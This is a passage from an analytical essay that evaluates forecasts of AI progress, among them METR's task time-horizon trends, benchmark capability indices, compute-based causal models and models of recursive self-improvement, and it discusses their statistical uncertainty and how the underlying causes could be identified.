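The size of the error depends partly on METR's revisions to its task suite. On the original suite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 56 minutes, so the 207-day trend predicts 97 minutes for GPT-5, whose measured horizon was 138 minutes. On the January 2026 suite, the trend predicts 104 minutes, and the measured horizon was 214. Changing the tasks increased the error from about 40 percent to about 100 percent for the same AI systems.

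The measurement of Opus 4.6 is also very uncertain, with Metavert giving an interval of 5.3 to 60.6 hours. The main forecast of 3.2 hours falls below that interval, and the 143-day forecast of 5.4 hours is just above its lower end. On METR's private tasks alone, the measurement was 7.2 hours, which would make the 143-day forecast only about 25 percent too low.

Kwa and colleagues' interval for the doubling time implies a forecast of 2.7 to 4.2 hours. They stated that most of their uncertainty came from possible changes in the trend and from differences between their tasks and real work, but their calculations included neither. If shocks of about one doubling a year accumulate, as in a random walk with drift, six years of data justify a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.8 to 13 hours, which just includes the outcome of 12 hours. On this assumption, the outcome is strong evidence against the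 narrow interval but is compatible with steady exponential growth plus luck.

Kwa and colleagues included o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, in their revised paper, so the 207-day estimate isn't fully out-of-sample for the year it is used to forecast. They found o3 above the long-run trend (p = 0.006) and recommended a formal test for a change of slope if fast growth continued.

METR's 88.6-day doubling time seems to do much better, giving 15 hours when extended from 60 minutes over the same 346 days, but it mostly describes that period instead of forecasting it. METR estimated it in January 2026 from results that included o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which together cover nine of the eleven months.

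A fairer test starts from Claude Opus 4.5, whose corrected time horizon is 4.9 hours. Opus 4.6 was released 73 days later. By then, the horizon would have reached 8.7 hours if it doubled every 88.6 days, or 6.3 hours if it doubled every 196.5 days. The measured horizon of Opus 4.6 was 12 hours on the full suite, which favors the faster trend, but 7.2 hours on private tasks, which is between the two forecasts. Over this short period, the 4.8-hour difference between task sets is larger than the 2.4-hour difference between trends.

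The target date of the paper's best-known forecast has not yet arrived. Kwa and colleagues expected AI systems to reach a time horizon of one month around mid-2029, with an 80 percent interval roughly two years wide. According to METR's summary, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, fitting only the 2024 and 2025 systems brought the date forward by about 2.5 years.

The results since then could move that date even if the growth rate is unchanged. Going from Opus 4.6's time horizon of 12 hours to 167 hours takes 3.8 doublings, which at 207 days each leads to April 2028. The same doubling time starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet leads to May 2029. The earlier date assumes the unexpected gains of 2025 were permanent, but the later date still holds if time horizons eventually return to the old trend line.

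A forecast based on a different measure proved wrong sooner. Researchers used data from 2019 to April 2026 to extrapolate the length of tasks that AI systems can do without writing out any intermediate reasoning. Their median forecast was that this length could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, and they expected it to reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, probably manages 15 to 40 minutes. Astra solves nearly every task in that suite too, so the estimate is rough, ranging from 8 minutes to an hour. Even 8 minutes would exceed the 2028 forecast more than a year early.

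### A forecast from many AI benchmarks

Ho and colleagues extrapolated their capability index in much the same way. They estimated that the leading systems had gained 0.55 units a year (95 percent interval 0.45 to 0.67). From this they forecast a score of about 4.4 for October 2028, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5. They describe that gain as three times the improvement from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

They also convert the forecast into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a range of 2.6 to 30 weeks, but it is unclear what kind of weeks these are. Their formula converts a score of 4.4 into about 1,900 hours, which is 11 weeks of round-the-clock time or 48 working weeks of 40 hours. Neither matches the 17 weeks. Anyone who scores the forecast in 2028 will first have to determine which unit it uses, because METR counts working hours.

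The choice of benchmarks also adds uncertainty. When Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random, 95 percent of the estimated growth rates were between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year. Over three years, the higher rate leads to a projected time horizon about ten times as long as the lower rate does.

The same formula gives 181 minutes for GPT-5, and growth of 0.55 units a year raises that to 8.3 hours by the release of Opus 4.6. The measured values were 12 hours on METR's full suite and 7.2 hours on the private tasks, so the forecast did well, though it was only a few months old.

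Ho and colleagues also ran a hindcast. They fitted a line to the leading systems up to the start of September 2024 and extended it over the following year. The line slightly underestimated the progress that followed. They had deliberately chosen a difficult cut-off, just before companies began to release reasoning models, so the small error is some evidence in the method's favour. However, this is a single hindcast, and a small error on the index can be a large error in hours, since 0.2 units roughly doubles the time horizon. A stricter test would also rebuild the index from scores available in September 2024, because results on later benchmarks affect the estimated capability of earlier systems.

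Extrapolating only the most recent stretch of the same data can also give a poor forecast. The index rose from 1.60 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 1.81 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. Extending that slow trend to August 2025 would have given a forecast of 2.0, but GPT-5 scored 2.65, a difference equivalent to a factor of 11 in time horizon. Neither rule for choosing a start date has worked every time, since the recent trend was much too slow in 2024 and METR's long-run trend was much too slow in 2025.

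### Telling a new slope from noise

Growth clearly looks faster after 2023, but a series with random shocks will have fast and slow stretches even if its underlying rate never changes. METR's values give a rough sense of how strong the evidence is for a change in the underlying rate. Time horizons grew by about 1.4 doublings a year between GPT-2 in February 2019 (2 seconds) and the November 2023 version of GPT-4 (3.6 minutes), then by about 3.2 doublings a year up to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 (320 minutes).

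If we again assume that shocks of one doubling a year accumulate, the standard error of the average growth rate is about 0.46 doublings a year for the first period and 0.70 for the second, so the standard error of the difference is 0.84. The observed difference of 1.7 is about two standard errors. On the original suite, the rates are 1.7 and 2.5 doublings a year, and the difference is less than one standard error.

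A change of two standard errors is normally significant only if the analyst chose its date in advance. An analyst who searches for the most convincing date has many chances to find one by chance, so the usual 5 percent threshold rises from about two standard errors to about three for a search over the middle 70 percent of a long record. The evidence would be stronger if most of the noise were temporary measurement error, which averages out over a longer series, but a seven-year record can't establish that.

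The error ranges are also too wide for the record to show a trend over a few months, though it can show one over several years. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that METR's ranges for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, even though Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months later and was obviously better to use.

Ho and colleagues built a detector for accelerations and tested it on simulated histories. It fits two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, choosing the breakpoint along with the slopes, and flags an acceleration if the second slope is more than twice the first. At a moderate noise level, it detected a doubling of the growth rate within two to three months when every system sped up. Noise mattered most. Raising it from half the baseline to four times the baseline made detection take about four times as long.

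The detector also raised false alarms in an average of 38 percent of simulated histories with no acceleration. The rate ranged from 14 to 54 percent, depending on the noise and the length of the record. Even if the detector never missed a real acceleration, an alarm would multiply the odds of one by 1/0.38, or 2.6, which would raise a probability of 50 percent to 72 percent. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using it to flag cases for further investigation.

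On the real data, the detector put the breakpoint in April 2024. The slope was 0.352 units a year before then and 0.689 after, a ratio of 1.95. That is just below the threshold of two, but the threshold is arbitrary, so the narrow miss matters little. The breakpoint comes several months before the first reasoning models, so either something else contributed to the faster growth or the method can't date a change to within a few months.

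Ho and colleagues note that growth in METR's series also appeared to accelerate in 2024, with the doubling time falling from seven months to four. Because both series cover mostly the same AI systems, their agreement is weak evidence that the faster growth will last.

*METR time horizons now 10x/year* treats METR's January 2026 update as confirmation of the speed-up, which was originally based on about six systems. The update does add evidence, because new AI systems shortened the doubling time on the original tasks. It was 109 days since 2024, down from the 143 days that Kwa and colleagues had found for the 2024 systems. The further drop to 89 days came mainly from new tasks. The same post predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027 for economic reasons, but no change-point test can assess that prediction.

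### Steady, accelerating or flattening

The shape of the curve matters even more over long periods. In an exponential trend, every doubling takes the same time. Suppose instead that each doubling takes r times as long as the one before. If the next one takes D months, then n doublings take

D(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r) months.

When r is below 1, growth is faster than exponential, and the time horizon becomes infinite after D/(1 − r) months. When r is above 1, growth is slower than exponential. The table assumes a current time horizon of 12 hours and a next doubling that takes four months.

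| Each doubling takes | Two years ago | One year ago | In three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent less time than the last (r = 0.95) | 21 minutes | 1.8 hours | 39,000 hours |
| The same time (r = 1) | 11 minutes | 1.5 hours | 6,100 hours |
| 5 percent more time than the last (r = 1.05) | 5 minutes | 1.2 hours | 2,400 hours |

The values for two years ago differ by a factor of less than five, about as much as the two ends of METR's interval for the November 2023 version of GPT-4. The values for three years from now differ by a factor of 16, from a little over one working year to about 19 working years. A small bend that is hard to see in the record therefore largely determines the forecast.

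*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reached a similar conclusion with METR's own results. It fitted four curves to data running up to GPT-5.2, from December 2025: one exponential, two that grew faster than that, and one that flattened. When fitted to some of the results and used to predict the others, all four did about equally well, with Brier scores of 0.067. Yet the flattening curve almost never reached a time horizon of one month, while the others always did eventually. Adding the systems from before 2023 didn't change the ranking much, although a single smooth curve fit the visible kink in the longer record poorly.

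Predicting one more result for a known AI system is a weak test of the curve, because the model estimates each system's ability mostly from its other results, and that ability can differ from the curve. Hiding every system released after some date and forecasting all of their results would be a harder test, though with so few years of data it might not distinguish between the curves either.

METR defends the exponential by arguing that it fits the data well and that growth shows no sign of slowing. Kwa and colleagues found that, for systems up to early 2025, the exponential explained at least 96 percent of the variance in the logarithm of time horizons, while a straight line and a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date, both fit poorly. They avoided curves with more parameters because these could easily overfit data from only a dozen leading systems.

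These are good reasons to use an exponential as the default, but they don't rule out the alternatives. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the early part of a curve that later flattens looks exponential. They also point out that growth must become faster than exponential if anyone builds a system that can complete tasks of any length, because its time horizon would be infinite. Forecasters can expect either outcome and still agree about every measurement so far.

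### Forecasts from judgment

Forecasters can also weigh the trend against what else they know about AI. In early 2026, when Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest time horizon in METR's series, at about five hours, extending the long-run trend gave just under 20 hours by the end of the year. A METR staff member who made software engineering forecasts at that time wrote a month later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, that the forecasts already felt "much too conservative." The forecasters in the 2022 tournament had also underestimated AI progress, so expertise and good judgment haven't reliably corrected the error.

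Judgments about the distant future are harder to test. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report drafted mainly by language models and checked by the researchers, conclude that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to measure calibration. They describe a large survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey a year before. The median date for the full automation of labor moved from 2164 to 2116. The 69-year gap between the two newer dates is suspicious because the definitions are similar, and rewording a single definition can move the answers by 10 to 15 years.

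Large revisions to a forecast are informative even before the outcome is known. Forecasters who use the available evidence well should be about as likely to move their dates later as earlier, because they have already allowed for any change they could foresee. Sarma and colleagues find that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved toward earlier dates, and they treat this consistency as a stronger signal. But one surprise could have moved all three, because the people behind them were watching the same AI systems improve, so the consistency is weaker evidence than it looks.

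Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues made the opposite error in *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research and so improve faster and faster. They first estimated actual progress at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and later at about 75 percent. If progress stayed at 65 percent, an event that the scenario places 30 months after publication would happen after 46 months, or after 40 months at 75 percent. METR's long-run trend was too slow over much the same period, so actual progress was between the two.

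When forecasters grade their own work, an unfavorable grade is more credible than a favorable one. But the scenario's writers also decided which predictions to count, how to measure them and how much weight to give each. An average pace can hide the difference between predictions that came true on time and others that are nowhere near coming true. Outside graders with questions and scoring rules fixed in advance would avoid many of these problems. Without them, it is hard to know whether the rise from 65 to 75 percent means that AI progress sped up or that the mix of predictions changed.

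## Can a causal model do for AI forecasts what physics does for climate forecasts?

Extending METR's 2025 trend gave forecasts that were too low because growth sped up, and a trend line doesn't include the causes of such a change. A causal model describes how a quantity responds when its inputs change, so a forecaster can use one to work out what should happen to AI capability if companies stop adding chips at the present rate.

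Climate models help in judging long-range trends partly because physics constrains them. Energy is conserved, so a model in which the planet gains heat without a source must be wrong. Physicists have measured in the laboratory how carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation, independently of the temperature record that the models have to explain. The models can also simulate centuries of climate.

AI forecasters have no conservation law. The closest substitute is the limit on computation, since a company can't use more than its chips can perform. Researchers do measure some parameters separately, by training larger and smaller versions of the same AI system to estimate scaling laws. Forecasters can simulate as many histories as they like, but the main parameters in their equations are uncertain. Dynamo models of the Sun contain much better physics and still missed the height of Cycle 25, so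 a plausible mechanism isn't enough to make a forecast reliable.

### Time horizons and compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, explain METR's time horizon with two equations:

Y = F(AC)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ.

Y is the 50 percent time horizon, and C is training compute, the number of calculations a company performs to train an AI system. A is algorithmic efficiency. If A doubles, a training run achieves what used to take twice the compute. F can be any smooth function. In the second equation, which economists use to model how ideas are produced, algorithms improve faster when companies use more compute, E, for experiments. If β is positive, each further percentage improvement is harder to find than the last.

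Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ/A^β. This rate is steady when the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which happens when A grows λ/β times as fast as E. If training and experimental compute both grow at rate g, then

growth rate of time horizon = γ(1 + λ/β)g,

where γ is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1 percent more training compute with the same algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues add two facts from the record. Time horizons grew at a constant rate from 2019 to 2025, and so, roughly, did OpenAI's research compute. It follows that γ was constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute will halve the growth rate of time horizons.

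They tested whether γ is constant using Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of AI models whose members differ in size but share nearly the same algorithms. A single slope explained 91 percent of the variation in log time horizon within each family and benchmark, over a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute. Correcting for an inefficient balance between model size and training data raised this to 95 percent. These are good fits, but the Qwen time horizons are estimated from scores on other AI benchmarks, and the Llama time horizons were measured less carefully than METR's usual ones.

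The fitted value of γ is about 0.45. Whitfill and colleagues also quote an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. Together these imply that time horizons grow 0.45 × (1 + 0.95), or about 0.9, times as fast as compute. If research staff, whose numbers grew more slowly, also count as an input, the figure is about 0.7. Time horizons and compute at OpenAI actually grew at nearly the same rate, so the implied figures match the observed growth only roughly.

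The Llama and Qwen test also covers only the first equation, because comparing systems that share the same algorithms can't show what makes algorithms improve. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that other models with a constant γ would pass the same test. Their estimate of algorithmic progress, 3.5-fold a year, is very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

### A seven-year delay

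Whitfill and colleagues forecast time horizons using OpenAI's projections of its computing budget, as reported in the press. In these projections, compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and then slows. Their model forecasts a one-month time horizon in 2033, compared with 2029 under simple extrapolation. At 80 percent reliability, the model's date is seven years later than the extrapolated one.

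The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the doublings they require fall after the slowdown. If the slowdown lengthens the doubling time from 7 months to 21, each remaining doubling adds 14 months of delay. Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 80 percent reliability is about a tenth of its 50 percent time horizon, or 3.3 doublings behind, and those doublings alone add almost four years of delay.

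The forecast starts from a growth rate that may already be out of date. METR's fit to systems since 2024 gives a doubling time of about 89 days, less than half the long-run figure. Unless the growth rate of compute also more than doubled, time horizons have stopped growing in proportion to compute. Reasoning models may partly explain this, because they use extra compute while answering, and the equations include only compute for training and experiments. A faster starting rate would also shorten the delays caused by a slowdown. If the doubling time tripled from 89 days to 267, each remaining doubling would add about six months of delay instead of 14.

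A falling γ would lengthen the delays. The largest Llama and Qwen systems gained somewhat less from extra compute than the smaller ones. When Whitfill and colleagues let γ decline to match, the fit improved slightly, and the delay for a one-week time horizon grew from two years to seven. Thirty data points from these two families therefore leave the size of the delay very uncertain, even if the rest of the model is right.

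The most disputed assumption is that experimental compute alone limits how fast algorithms improve. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve the algorithms for their successors faster and faster without any more chips. In the equations, adding a million AI researchers would not speed up progress, because the supply of chips would still limit their experiments. Whitfill and colleagues say that their model holds only while this assumption is approximately true.

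They tested the assumption by adding research staff as an input. Halving compute growth then cut time-horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. But this version counts only human staff, whose numbers at OpenAI grew 1.6-fold a year, and it gives labor about two-thirds of the weight in research. If AI systems began to supply much of that labor, its growth would depend on AI capability, and the near-proportional result would no longer follow.

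### Models in which AI speeds up AI research

Forecasters began to model how AI could speed up AI research by extending models based on compute. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much compute it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain, and when someone could afford it. Her median date was about 2050. Tom Davidson's 2023 model added AI systems that take over research tasks, and with his settings it gave 2040. Compute and algorithms then advanced faster than these models assumed, and updated versions give dates around 2030.

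Those updates corrected the inputs but didn't test the comparison with the brain, and estimates of the compute required under that comparison differ by orders of magnitude. A thousandfold difference is ten doublings, which moves the date by ten years if compute and algorithms together double effective compute every year, and by twenty if they double it every two years. Sarma and colleagues also point out that Davidson's result depends mainly on how fast and how far AI can automate research, which are just as uncertain.

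The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the group behind *AI 2027*, uses METR's time horizon as its benchmark instead of the brain. It extends the METR trend to the level at which AI systems could do all of a company's coding, which the forecasters have to guess. It then adjusts the trend for slower growth in compute and staff, for AI's help with research, and for the possibility that each doubling of time horizon is easier than the last. After coding is automated, progress depends mainly on research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. The model runs many simulations with different parameter values, some drawn from data and the rest from what the group calls "intuitive guesses."

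With forecaster Eli Lifland's settings, the model's median date for fully automated coding was late 2030. He set his own median later, at mid-2032, mostly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. His 80 percent interval runs from mid-2027 to 2085. Superintelligence followed automated coding within a year in 26 percent of simulations, and Lifland's own estimate was 30 percent.

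The interval's width fairly reflects the uncertainty, but its center depends heavily on the equations. The AI Futures Project's new model has a median for automated coding about three to five years later than its April 2025 model did. The group attributes most of the shift to better modeling of how AI speeds up research, and less to new evidence. With Daniel Kokotajlo's settings, replacing the faster-than-exponential trend in time horizons with an exponential one pushes the forecast for automated coding another five years later. Both curves fit METR's data about equally well, so the data can't be used to choose between them.

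### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI progress could speed up even if companies stopped adding staff and compute. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, capable systems add to research effort, and more research produces better algorithms. The strength of the loop is the product of its links:

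return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability.

Each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1 percent change in another. Progress accelerates by itself if the product of these elasticities is greater than one.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. They assume that both triple each year, which gives a return of 1. They use 6.5 for the effect of algorithms on capability, from a regression of Epoch's capability index on the logarithm of training compute. Epoch publishes the index in much smaller units than the original paper used. With these values, the product exceeds one if each extra index point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

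Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with a rough estimate of the actual effect. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers' productivity. Anthropic staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, which works out to ln(4)/16, or about 9 percent, per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, and conclude that the feedback is strengthening but can't yet sustain itself.

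The conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9 and 15 percent suggests, because published estimates of growth in algorithmic efficiency vary widely. The table shows how the threshold changes with this growth if the other values stay the same.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Threshold per index point |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 13% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

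With the highest estimate, 9 percent is enough. Faster growth in research effort raises the threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. If such agents made up 5 percent of research spending and kept growing at that pace, the threshold would rise to about 21 percent.

The 9 percent figure is also an average over a period in which AI became more useful. If the effect rose steadily from zero, the latest index point would be worth about 17 percent, just above the threshold. If productivity actually doubled, a gain near the top of METR's survey of technical workers, the latest point would be worth only about 9 percent. Cunningham and colleagues add that engineers' productivity gains overstate the gain in research, which also needs compute. Better surveys of engineers would therefore narrow the uncertainty but not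 remove it.

Some evidence suggests that the loop weakens as AI systems use up the easy improvements. In a METR experiment, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress leveled off after they had spent a few thousand dollars per run. Feedback can also stall if AI improves only part of the process. If two necessary steps each take half of the compute, cutting one step's compute to zero only doubles overall efficiency.

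### Causes that rose together

All these models need separate estimates of the effects of compute, algorithms and research labor, but the three increased together as investment grew. Several explanations therefore fit the same record, and more data of the same kind can't show which is right. Economists call this an identification problem. Climate modelers have similar difficulty separating the warming caused by greenhouse gases from the cooling caused by aerosols.

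Suppose that compute and time horizons have both doubled 1.7 times a year. One explanation is that compute drives all progress, including better algorithms, as in Whitfill and colleagues' model. Another is that researchers improve algorithms at a steady pace regardless of compute, and compute contributes only through γ, which is 0.45. Both explanations fit the past exactly. The table shows how much time horizons would grow over the next three years under each explanation.

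| Explanation | Growth of compute continues | Growth of compute halves |
|---|---|---|
| Compute drives everything | 34-fold | 6-fold |
| Algorithms improve at their own pace | 34-fold | 15-fold |

The constant growth that Whitfill and colleagues rely on makes the two explanations impossible to tell apart. Their prediction about a slowdown comes from the second equation, which the record does not test. Small irregularities in the record help only a little in separating the explanations. If two causes have a correlation of ρ, the variance of each estimated effect is 1/(1 − ρ²) times as large as it would be for uncorrelated causes. At a correlation of 0.98, the variance is about 25 times as large and the standard errors are about five times as large.

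The value of 6.5 for the effect of algorithms has a related weakness. Cunningham and colleagues take it from the effect of compute by assuming that doubling algorithmic efficiency is equivalent to doubling training compute. They cite work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who found that algorithms improved by about 1.5-fold a year for small training runs and 2.5-fold for the largest. Over five years, those rates compound to gains of about 8-fold and 98-fold. Some of the apparent gain from algorithms may therefore come from scale, and would disappear if companies stopped scaling up. Whitfill and colleagues' first equation, in which only the product AC matters, rests on the same assumption of equivalence.

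### Breaking the link

A slowdown in compute would help distinguish between the explanations in the table if research continued at its old pace. But research might slow too, since a fall in investment would also reduce hiring. A chip shortage that affected one company while it kept hiring would be more informative.

Researchers can separate the effects of compute and algorithms directly, without waiting for a slowdown, by running controlled experiments. They train systems with old and new algorithms, each at several levels of compute, and compare the results. The comparison also shows whether new algorithms help more at large scale, though the largest runs are too expensive to repeat many times. These experiments measure how much an algorithm helps once someone has found it, but they don't show whether compute, people or AI systems made the discovery possible.

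Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies find this out by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and experimental compute. This would be expensive, so they also propose varying AI labor instead of human labor, or asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute or both. A randomized trial could also give some researchers a more capable AI system than others, which would measure the least certain link in the feedback loop. Companies could help without running an experiment by publishing the share of their research budget spent on running AI systems, for which Cunningham and colleagues found no data.

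### Testing the models on each other

A perfect-model experiment would show how much a forecaster could learn from the present record if one of these models were true. A researcher would choose parameter values for the AI Futures model, simulate AI progress from 2019 to 2040, and add measurement errors as large as METR's. A second researcher would see only the simulated data through 2026, fit Whitfill and colleagues' model and a simple trend to it, and forecast the 2030s. They would then swap the two models' roles and repeat the test many times to measure how often each method's forecast intervals contain the simulated outcome.

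A simple calculation suggests that the results would be discouraging for the feedback models. It compares two simulated worlds in which algorithmic efficiency starts by tripling each year while staff and compute stay fixed. A 1 percent rise in efficiency makes further improvements arrive 1.1 percent faster in the first world, so progress accelerates, but only 0.9 percent faster in the second, so progress slows. After a year, efficiency has risen 3.2-fold in the first world and 2.8-fold in the second, and present estimates are far too imprecise to detect that difference. Yet a thousandfold improvement takes four and a half years in the first world and nine in the second.

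Ho and colleagues ran a small experiment of this kind when they tried their acceleration detector on simulated histories, but they were testing a method for noticing a change in the trend, not a causal model's forecasts.

Sarma and colleagues name several gaps that such experiments could help fill. Individuals or small teams build the influential models, and outsiders have not systematically tried to reproduce the results, find coding errors or test other assumptions. Sarma and colleagues call for independent replications, a common record of each model's parameter choices, and teams that look for conditions under which a forecast fails. They also want competing models with different structures, because agreement between similar models may reflect a shared mistake. That risk applies to the compute model and the study of self-sustaining acceleration, since Whitfill is an author of both and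 both rely on the same equation for how research produces ideas.
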